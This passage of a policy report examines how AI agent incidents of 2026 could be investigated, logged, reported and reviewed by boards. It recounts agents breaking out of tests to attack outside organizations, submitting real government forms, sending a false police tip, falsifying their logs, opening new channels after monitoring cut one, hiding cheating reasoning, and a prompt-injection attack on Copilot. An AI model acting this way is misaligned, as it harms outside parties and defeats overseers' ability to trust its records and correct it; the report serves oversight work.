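The developers have a serious case for investigating these incidents themselves. They hold nearly all the evidence, and few outsiders know how to rerun a model from the middle of a log or study its internal activity. Within a week of starting its search, Anthropic also told the victims and the public about break-ins that might otherwise have stayed secret, and it then published a second report that was much more critical of its models. OpenAI gave outsiders over a thousand unedited logs while it was still investigating. METR called this an excellent precedent and worried that harsh treatment would make companies less willing to repeat it.

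Critics can reply that a developer investigating itself has money and legal liability at stake. It therefore has reasons to describe a break-in as a technical fault, say little about what its managers knew and publish when it suits the company. The Record expected the Hugging Face attack to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, accepted that OpenAI had no malicious intent but called for "radical transparency".

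The record of 2026 partly supports both sides. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic lied, and Anthropic corrected its mistaken verdict in six weeks, whereas Microsoft took six months to correct its post about the stolen key. But the early accounts erred in the companies' favor. Anthropic blamed the test setup before it had properly studied the models, and OpenAI's first post did not mention the July 4 warning. Publishing in stages is sensible during an emergency, when defenders need information quickly. OpenAI's delay in contacting Services Australia is harder to defend, because it told the agency about a flaw in the agency's website four weeks after writing up the incident.

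After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log all such incidents and submit the most serious to deeper investigation, The Decoder reported. Even a voluntary system would be an improvement, but a company could still decline to take part or restrict the questions. Air-crash investigators get the manufacturer's expertise without giving it that much control. Under a similar arrangement, OpenAI's engineers would still have supplied the logs and explained their systems, but investigators would have decided which dates to cover and could have asked why the tests resumed after July 4.

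## The evidence needed to investigate an AI agent

Investigators who can choose their own questions still need records to answer them. Unlike a crashed airliner, which leaves wreckage, an AI agent leaves mostly text and settings. These are usually stored on its developer's computers, and the developer may routinely delete them. Two groups of researchers have tried to work out which of these records an investigation needs.

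### Where the cause may lie

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapted aviation's methods for studying human error. They treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes, which can lie in the system, the context or the agent's reasoning.

System causes are choices that stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary software that feeds text to the model and carries out its commands. One mistake in these choices can cause many similar incidents, and even the developer may struggle to find it. In April 2025, an OpenAI update caused the model GPT-4o to flatter its users. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the flattery.

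Contextual causes are specific to the particular job. The user's instructions may be vague, a tool may be broken or give the agent more access than it needs, or a web page may contain a prompt injection, text someone planted to hijack the agent.

The third group, which the framework calls cognitive errors, covers what the agent did with all this. The agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good plan incorrectly. An agent adding payments to a website, for example, might miss existing code, misunderstand that subscriptions bill customers repeatedly, build its own card form when a safer one was available, or leave out error handling. These labels describe behavior and do not assume that the agent thinks like a person.

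Most incidents involve more than one kind of cause. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal private data. The scaffolding had not filtered out the instructions, the email was in an inbox that Copilot could read, and the model followed them. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had confused the attacker's commands with the user's or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. If it confused them with the user's, it needs a better way of marking who wrote what, but if it recognized them as malicious, that suggests a problem in training.

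The framework's list of system causes covers only technical choices, although the aviation method it draws on also classifies failures by supervisors and whole organizations. OpenAI's decision to start another large test days after its July 4 security incident, for example, would not fit on the list. An investigator would need to add management decisions to it and collect the emails and meeting notes that record them.

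### The records that can test each explanation

Ezell and colleagues link each kind of cause to the evidence that could confirm it or rule it out. In simplified form:

| Record | What it contains | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Instructions, pages and files the agent read, its chain of thought, its actions and their times | All three kinds of cause |
| System documentation and access | Exact model version, training methods, recent changes, scaffolding code and the model itself | System causes, and any explanation that needs a rerun |
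| Tool information | Versions, permissions, error messages and the state of each tool before and after use | Contextual causes |

Under the proposal, a developer wouldn't have to hand over all of this at once. The first incident report would include a redacted log, the exact version of the model and a description of its tools. The developer would keep the rest in case investigators asked for it, including details such as what was in an online shopping cart before the agent acted. Users also hold some of the evidence, such as the permissions they granted and their browser settings. A developer could ask them to send it voluntarily, as software companies already do with crash reports.

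*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list, based on the views of 23 experts. The paper is mainly about attacks on agents, but it notes that the same description of an agent could help when the agent itself causes the incident, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The most important addition to the log is the agent's memory. Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, so a false or malicious note can cause harm long after the agent stored it. The log therefore has to record everything the agent reads from memory and every change it makes to it. If the agent can alter a data source, or the source has no version number, investigators need a full copy of the source as it was when the agent used it.

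Investigators also need a record of the agent's permissions. An agent may act with its user's access rights or under its own identity, and it may have received its task from another agent, so the record should show who originally started each task. It should also distinguish what the system's design allowed from what happened. For example, an agent may have had access to twenty tools but used two, or a person may have approved every step in one run and none in the next.

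When several agents work together, investigators need all the messages between them and a record of which agents took part, because the combination may fail even when each agent works as intended. In the attack on Hugging Face, the log of a single agent would not have explained why about 700 of them joined in.

Pustozerova and colleagues also warn about records that are complete but meaningless. A log may show where on a web page an agent clicked but not that it clicked an "approve" button, so someone has to save the page along with the click.

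### Keeping the records safe, and for long enough

An agent can tamper with its own log, as some of OpenAI's agents did in small tests. The logging system therefore has to be out of the agent's reach. It should also make later changes visible, for example by giving each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so that an altered entry no longer matches the code in the next one. These measures protect entries only after they are stored. An agent can still write a false entry, so investigators also need independent records from the tools and websites the agent used. Matching those records to the log can be difficult because different computers' clocks may not agree, which can make the order of events unclear.

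In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the guidance asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and look for root causes. Pustozerova and colleagues think researchers do not yet know how to store so much material efficiently, or how much activity before and after an incident the log needs to cover.

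How long developers keep the evidence is just as important. In 2025 Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that the developer can extend once somebody reports an incident, and longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that handle money. They acknowledge that a full investigation may be impossible when a customer has chosen to have nothing stored.

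Keeping logs for a short default period works only if somebody notices the incident quickly. Anthropic found the logs of its January 2026 break-in more than six months later, in August. Under a strict six-month limit, they would already have been deleted. The European Union's AI Act requires the logs it covers to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who corrupts an agent gradually could outlast that period.

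Developers could reasonably keep logs of their own security tests for several years. Privacy is less of a concern than usual, because an exercise against a fictional company rarely needs customer data. The cost of storing so many logs is a stronger objection, but a developer could reduce it by routinely scanning the logs for signs of internet access and keeping the flagged ones longest. When Anthropic ran this kind of scan, it flagged only about 2% of its logs for closer review. The developer would still need to keep a sample of the others in case the scan had missed something, as Anthropic's July search did.

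Missing logs already prevented Microsoft from confirming how it lost its signing key. With AI agents, the model can be missing as well.

### Preserving the model

Developers update their models often, and a new version may behave differently under the same name. Investigators need the exact version that caused the incident, along with its system prompt, scaffolding and safety filters. They also need its runtime settings, including temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. An ordinary company archive might keep only released models, but unreleased models carried out two of Anthropic's four break-ins.

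A model can also become unavailable overnight for reasons unconnected with the investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 a US export control order made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using them. The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare. Under such an order, a British investigator could lose access halfway through an inquiry. A developer can, however, withdraw a dangerous model from customers and still keep a locked copy for investigators.

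### Reasoning that may not show the real cause

An agent's chain of thought may leave out or misrepresent the real cause of its actions, even though it looks like the best evidence of why the agent acted. During its break-in, Claude Mythos 5 followed only 1% of its actions with a clear description of new evidence as a sign of the real internet. When Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. An investigator who had read only the chain of thought would probably have called the break-in an honest mistake.

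When investigators question a model after an incident, its answer can depend on how they word the question. Anthropic found that asking "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from asking directly whether the model was on the real internet. Investigators should therefore treat a model's answer more like an experimental result than a witness statement, and publish the exact question with it.

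Training can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalizing models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide that reasoning. To judge how far to trust a chain of thought, an investigator would want the training records, since only they can show whether the developer rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote there.

### What a rerun can and cannot show

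Investigators with a preserved model could rerun an incident in a rebuilt setting, as Anthropic did. They would learn little from a single rerun, because a model's output is partly random and two runs from the same starting point can end differently. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 the same hacking exercise 43 times, and the model took unauthorized actions in nine runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

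Rarer behavior takes many more reruns to reproduce. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, an investigator who reruns the test 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the misbehavior. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 reruns. Failing to reproduce an incident is therefore weak evidence that it was a fluke or that a repair has worked.

With enough runs, this method can identify conditions that made the incident more likely. Anthropic's research model had attacked other organizations after the machine it was supposed to attack shut down. In reruns, Anthropic told the model it could end the task without penalty if the exercise was broken. The model then gave up every time, within four steps of finding its target gone. This is strong evidence that the lack of an acceptable way to stop contributed to the attack. In another experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems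 named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. A warning at the start of a long task may have little effect.

Those results apply to the rebuilt setting, which differed from the original. Another Claude model invented the outside systems' responses. The reruns began partway through the original logs, so a model might have continued an attack only because it had already started one. AI graders scored most of the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check every score. The company trusts comparisons between two versions of an experiment more than any single percentage. That seems right, since a grader's errors should affect both versions similarly.

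A harder problem is that models may suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might make the same claim there and still cause harm, as Mythos 5 did. Investigators cannot let a model attack real companies again to find out, but they can make the simulation more convincing and compare its results with logs from ordinary use.

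Even a perfect rerun would leave some questions unanswered. It could show that a model tends to ignore warnings, but not what in its training produced the tendency. It also could not explain why nobody checked whether the test machines had internet access. Investigators have to interview people and read their messages to find that out.

### Who could see the logs and run the model

Developers have good reasons to limit access to this evidence, even though outsiders have good reasons to want it. Activity logs can contain users' names, medical questions or passwords. The scaffolding and training records are trade secrets, and a copy of the model would be extremely valuable to a thief. Pustozerova and colleagues add that someone might deliberately cause an incident at a competitor to force the disclosure of its secrets in a report.

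They propose separating the evidence that developers preserve from what gets published. A court or an investigator might see detailed records while the public saw only broad categories. However, a rare combination of details could still identify the company, and very broad categories would hide important differences. This approach suits statistics on many incidents better than a report on a single major incident, where readers need to know what failed.

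Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators use the model at the developer's offices, or through a special connection that also lets them examine its internal activity. They also note that British and American government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Few regulators have the expertise to do this alone. The UK AI Security Institute does, and in October 2026 it published an independent report on its Mythos 5 incident alongside Anthropic's. METR's agreement with Anthropic is another workable arrangement, though it depends on Anthropic's consent.

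It would be safest for the developer to keep the model on its own computers and have its engineers operate it. The investigators would choose what to change in each rerun and receive every result, including the failures. Otherwise the developer could do twenty reruns and show the investigators only the three that made it look best. Employees of rival developers could explain general methods but should not see the logs.

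### A worked example: 20 visa applications

In 2026 an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department during testing. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, according to Hoefer. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it there.

A State Department official said that the department received one application in May and 19 in August, that it processed none of them, and that nobody had hacked its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the department in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this type of behavior as much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It does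 not name the organizations involved and gives less detail than usual, partly at their request.

These facts fit several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Record that would test it | Risk if the record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions allowed the model to use any copy of the form | The system prompt and the exact task | Accusing the model of breaking a rule that nobody gave it |
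| The practice site or test software sent the model to the real form | Error messages, links and redirects | Blaming the model for a fault in the test |
| A web page contained hidden instructions | The full text of every page the model read | Overlooking an outside attacker |
| The model thought the real form was the practice copy | The page as the model saw it, its chain of thought and reruns | Confusing a mistake with recklessness |
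| The model recognized the real form and submitted it anyway | The same records, plus how training scored unfinished tasks | Confusing recklessness with a mistake |
| The model meant to fill out the form but not send it | Each click, matched to the button on the page | Treating a slip as a decision |
| Software resent the form automatically | Times, run numbers and scaffolding records | Counting one decision as several |

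An investigator would first establish whether the 19 applications from August came from 19 separate runs or from one run that made repeated attempts, and how many other runs reached the same broken page and sent nothing. If the model submitted the real form in 19 of 20 runs, the behavior was almost routine, but if it did so in 19 of 10,000, it was rare and a short series of reruns would probably miss it.

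The web records come next, because they could quickly rule out a redirect or an attacker. Hoefer's account describes the model finding the real form by itself, which makes a redirect less likely. Ruling out an attacker would also affect the official classification, because the federal guidance uses the term "control incident" only when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break through its operator's controls and an attacker's instructions are not the primary cause. A single accidental click is unlikely to explain 20 applications over several months, but a confusing button could have caused the same mistake repeatedly.

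That would leave the hardest question, whether the model recognized that the form was real. The investigator could restart the model just after the practice page failed, using an imitation of the State Department's site. One set of reruns would change nothing else. A second would add a notice that the form was real and that officials would receive it. A third would let the model report a broken page and stop without penalty. If the notice alone prevented most submissions, the model had probably mistaken the real form for part of the practice. If the model kept submitting despite the notice but stopped when it could do so without penalty, pressure to finish the task would be a better explanation. In either case, the investigator would have to consider that the model might have recognized the site as an imitation.

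If Anthropic had deleted the activity logs, the State Department would still have the 20 forms and their arrival times, and Anthropic's staff could confirm that the practice page was broken and the model had internet access. An investigator could conclude from this evidence that the test setup made the incident possible but could not determine the model's part in it, and the report should say so.

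Investigators could easily stop at the setup, as Anthropic first did with its break-ins, because all the surviving evidence would point there. They would probably recommend restricting internet access during tests, which Anthropic has since done for some types of access, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). That is sensible, but it would not protect a customer whose agent needs the internet for its work and comes across a broken page.

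Missing logs could also make the model look worse. The White House's task force on advanced AI described the incidents reported by Anthropic as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Fraud normally involves an intention to deceive, and the forms alone could not show whether the model had anything like that intention.

Other incidents might help fill the gap. IANS reports that another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". If that model had also encountered a broken practice page, the test setup would look like the common cause. If it had not, an investigator would look harder at how Anthropic trained both models.

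The comparison would require logs from both cases, which could easily have been lost. If Anthropic had kept its test logs for only 30 days, it would have deleted the record of the May application by the end of June, nearly three months before it found the problem. Nobody could then have checked whether the model had sent that first form for the same reason as the 19 that followed.

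## Which AI agent incidents must be reported, and to whom, 2026

A board can investigate only the incidents it hears about. In 2026 the public learned of most AI agent break-ins because a developer, a victim or a government tester chose to disclose them, sometimes late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

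No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report such a break-in. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization, so it is hard to apply when an agent acts by itself. Once CISA finishes the rule, CIRCIA will require operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents. The other possible sources of a reporting duty are three state laws and the European Union's AI Act, but it is doubtful whether any of them covers the attack on Hugging Face.

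### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law covers four kinds of incident:

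- someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

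California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. About 700 agents had attacked another company, but nobody was hurt. The rule on deception comes closest to covering the incident. The agents found a new way to communicate after OpenAI took away the first, and some experimented with falsifying their logs. But OpenAI could argue that this did not make a catastrophe materially more likely, and the developer makes that judgment first.

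New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both give developers 72 hours to report to the state, a shorter deadline than California's, but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI probably did not have to file a report in July, and these laws would probably not have changed that. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

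A short deadline also helps little if it starts only when the developer discovers the problem. An Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A duty to check test logs regularly would have helped more than a 72-hour deadline.

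### The European Union

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The Commission's guidance, which is not binding, adds cybersecurity breaches.

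The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the act, gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They keep their records of the incident for at least five years. This is sensible because the authorities hear about incidents early and the company still has time to find the cause.

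OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, Fischer and Presta report. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

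It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report. The attack killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. Some lawyers also argue that the act's research exemption covers agents that are being tested, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the European rules would not cover most of the incidents of 2026.

GovAI also points out that once a developer reports an incident, the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make the developer share what it learned with the rest of the industry. The AI Office can investigate, but it can also fine the company, so engineers have less reason to be candid with it than with a no-fault investigator.

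### What Washington has asked for

The federal government has asked for much more than the states, but has made none of it law. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). On December 3, the signatories agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, and they set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Auditors might notice incidents that a developer has missed, although the developer chooses and pays them.

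On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It described reporting as a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, 2026, relaying a report by Axios). The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

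A White House statement cannot by itself create a legal duty for private companies; Congress would have to pass a law, or an agency would have to use a power it already has. But a developer might not feel free to refuse after the Commerce Department's export control order against Anthropic in June.

The task force first met formally on October 15. According to Hoefer, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. By the November 12 meeting, he was discussing national standards for such reports, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters. The task force had not adopted a rule.

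The most detailed federal document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published the day after the first meeting. Its ten practices are voluntary. They include preserving evidence, limiting agents' access to networks, running drills, telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Developers should also set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. That could have helped Hugging Face, which found an intruder in its systems without knowing whose it was.

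The attack on Hugging Face easily fits the document's definition of a control incident, which covers an agent's uninstructed actions whether or not they affect anyone outside the developer. But no developer has to use that definition, and the attack doesn't meet the one that California enforces.

The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. Hoefer notes that developers can share both control incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The agencies list severity scores as future work, so for now each developer would have to judge an event's severity itself.

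### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI made seven recommendations for improving the state and European rules:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it possible to tell more reliably whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
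6. Try out a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and pass the lessons to the rest of the industry.

Covering training and testing is the easiest of these to justify, because most of the known break-ins happened then. A law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them. Developers also often switch off safeguards for tests, as OpenAI did for ExploitGym, so a model can be more dangerous during testing than after release.

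The recommendation on data is just as important, because requiring companies to report an incident does not recover deleted logs. The European code's five-year rule covers information a company has gathered about a serious incident, so it does not protect the logs of a break-in that nobody has noticed. To be useful, a preservation rule would have to apply to all security tests from the start.

### Are near misses worth reporting?

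The industry's main objection is to mandatory reporting of near misses. The Frontier Model Forum represents Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the Hugging Face attack, argues that concrete thresholds or categories of harm should trigger mandatory reporting, and that companies should generally share near misses voluntarily. The Forum worries that broad rules would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies would each interpret a vague rule differently.

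Experience in other industries gives this some support. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting systems in nine fields, including nuclear power, medicine, rail and aviation. It cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate put near misses at up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Investigators would learn a great deal from collecting reports of all these incidents if they had enough staff to read them.

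But definitions can also be too narrow. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thieves also took the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves a comparable gap, because an agent can break into a stranger's computers without triggering a report if nobody is hurt.

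OpenAI had an internal security incident on July 4, a week before its agents began attacking Hugging Face on July 11. If near misses had to be reported within 72 hours, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 7, four days before the attack. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on July 19, after Hugging Face had already told the public. Officials might not have acted in four days, but OpenAI would have had to explain in writing what had happened, possibly before it started the next large test.

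The Forum's alternative is for companies to share such warnings with each other. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 covering vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements. However, all four developers whose agents got out of tests in 2026 were members. Anthropic did not begin checking its own tests until two days after OpenAI's public announcement, so any earlier private warning had not prompted a search.

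Voluntary reporting has worked well in aviation, where NASA's confidential system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA also runs a similar system for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some later left. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would adopt the aviation model. The companies compete fiercely, and their employees lack the unions that help run some aviation programs. There are also so few frontier developers that a single refusal would leave a large gap in the data.

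The Forum is right that a mandatory rule needs a clear trigger. "Reasonably foreseeable risk" is good enough for voluntary sharing, but a company facing a fine could not be sure which of its agents' thousands of blocked or failed attempts counted. A better rule would require a report when an agent enters an outside system without permission or escapes the network its developer meant to keep it in. Both events are easy to recognize. The first trigger would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and the second some of the warnings that come before an attack. Developers could share lesser near misses voluntarily.

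Such a rule would produce a manageable number of break-in reports. Anthropic scanned 481 million logs and knew of four serious break-ins. Escapes that harmed no outsider would add to the total, perhaps by a lot, but a developer could cover many runs with the same cause in one report.

The Forum also warns against deadlines that assume a company already knows the root cause. Wei and Heim suggest a short first report that the company can amend later, much as the European code allows. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI admitted in its apology to Australia that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

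### Safe harbor

Developers have the same reason to withhold information that companies had with the Board. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report against them. Safe harbor is meant to address this, and the idea predates the break-ins. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested that developers could pay a deposit when they joined a voluntary scheme and get it back gradually by participating in good faith.

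Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible. A company is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. In aviation, NASA collects the reports because it does not regulate airlines, and the FAA cannot use them for enforcement in most cases. NIST is similar in that it does not regulate AI, but developers may not see it as neutral because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic.

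The White House may be moving toward some legal protection for companies that report incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's site, says the task force advised agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. EconoTimes, relaying Reuters, describes only a discussion in which members wanted operators of critical infrastructure to be able to report without fear of legal consequences. Even if Emergent is right, advice to federal agencies would not stop a state or a victim from suing, so a developer's lawyers would want the protection in a statute.

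The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act is a poor substitute because it covers technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against one, so a developer's account of why its own agent misbehaved might not qualify. The act is also due to expire on December 11, 2026.

GovAI's proposal for a trial is sensible, because too much protection would also do harm. The safe harbor should prevent authorities from using an early report as evidence against the company that sent it, but it should not excuse the break-in or stop a victim from seeking damages with other evidence. A company that delayed reporting what it knew should lose the protection. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have lost it for the Medicare breach, because its security team had written up the breach at least 29 days before the company told Services Australia.

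## Review boards created or proposed for cyber and AI incidents, 2024 to 2026

After developers report incidents and near misses, GovAI wants independent investigations into why the more serious ones happened. This leaves open who should carry out the investigations. Australia and the European Union have already written review bodies for cyber incidents into law. In the United States, Senator Ed Markey, Senator Mark Warner and a bipartisan pair of House members have each proposed a new board, although Warner's would not investigate incidents.

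### Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board

Australia's parliament created the Cyber Incident Review Board in the Cyber Security Act 2024, and that part of the Act took effect in May 2025. The minister responsible for cyber security appoints a chair and between two and six other standing members, for terms of up to four years. The board can bring in members of an expert panel for a particular review, and the Department of Home Affairs lends it staff.

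The minister, the official who coordinates the national response to cyber incidents, an affected organization or a board member can refer an incident for review. The incident must be serious enough to threaten Australia's security or stability, involve novel or complex methods, or be of serious concern to the public. The board can't begin its review until the immediate response is over. Jeff Greene wanted the same delay in the United States after seeing the Salt Typhoon review compete with the emergency response.

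The minister must also approve a review's terms of reference. Under the Act, nobody may direct the members in their work, so a minister cannot tell them what to conclude. But a minister can stop a proposed review by withholding approval, and that power would have been enough to block a review of SolarWinds.

The chair of the Australian board can order a company to produce documents if it has refused a request for information, a power that the Board never got. A company that ignores the order risks a civil penalty of up to A$99,000, at the rates that applied when the Act became law. That amount would be negligible for a developer the size of OpenAI, so the order probably carries more weight with a local hospital or phone company. The power does not extend to compelling testimony.

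In return, companies get better protection than DHS offered in its 2023 draft. Courts generally cannot use material a company hands over, voluntarily or under order, as evidence against it. The members must publish a final report that does not apportion blame or let readers determine liability. They move sensitive material from the public version to a separate report for the minister and the prime minister.

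The Medicare breach looked like a good case for the Cyber Incident Review Board. An AI agent had entered a government health portal without being told to hack anything, which was novel and of public concern. The government instead gave a rapid review to the prime minister's department and other agencies, including the victim, Services Australia. It released the recommendations but withheld the findings, whereas the board would have had to publish a report. The rapid review had a narrower purpose, which was to examine the government's own arrangements, and it was finished within weeks. But it could not replace an independent inquiry into why OpenAI's agent behaved as it did.

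### The European Union's review mechanism

The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, assigns incident reviews to ENISA, the EU's existing cybersecurity agency. ENISA reviews a significant or large-scale incident if the European Commission or a network of national officials who manage cyber crises requests it and the countries concerned approve. It then writes a report on the main causes, the vulnerabilities involved and the lessons learned, with recommendations where appropriate.

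ENISA must consult governments, industry and, where appropriate, the organizations affected, and the people it consults must disclose possible conflicts of interest. The Act gives it no power to make any of them answer. ENISA can choose whether to publish a version of its report.

This arrangement has no members whom a new administration could dismiss, which is how the Board's work ended. But a government embarrassed by a break-in can refuse its approval, and a developer can decline to help.

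The EU could use ENISA to learn from an AI agent incident and leave enforcement to the Commission's AI Office. But a developer might tell ENISA very little for fear that the information would reach the AI Office. American phone companies had a similar worry about CISA and the Board.

### Senator Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations

The American proposal most similar to the NTSB came from Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in September 2026. The president would appoint the board's five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to one party (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The NTSB has the same membership rules.

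Markey's proposed board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own staff, including engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts. It would coordinate with the secretary of commerce but work separately from regulators and "without assigning legal fault or liability". Besides hacks by AI agents, it could study near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. Markey argued that the public was learning about the incidents "piecemeal", from companies with little incentive to disclose their failures.

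His bill would fix several of the Board's weaknesses, but its scope is too narrow. According to Johnson, the reviews would cover hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The usual legal definition of critical infrastructure, which Warner's bill also adopts, covers only systems so vital that losing them would debilitate the country's security, economy, or public health or safety.

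Most of the incidents of 2026 do not obviously fit:

- Hugging Face is a private company, and it would be hard to argue that losing it would debilitate the United States.
- Anthropic's models entered several outside organizations, but nothing public suggests that any of them was critical infrastructure.
- Services Australia belongs to another country's government.
- The State Department's visa site is a federal system, but the department said that nobody had hacked it.

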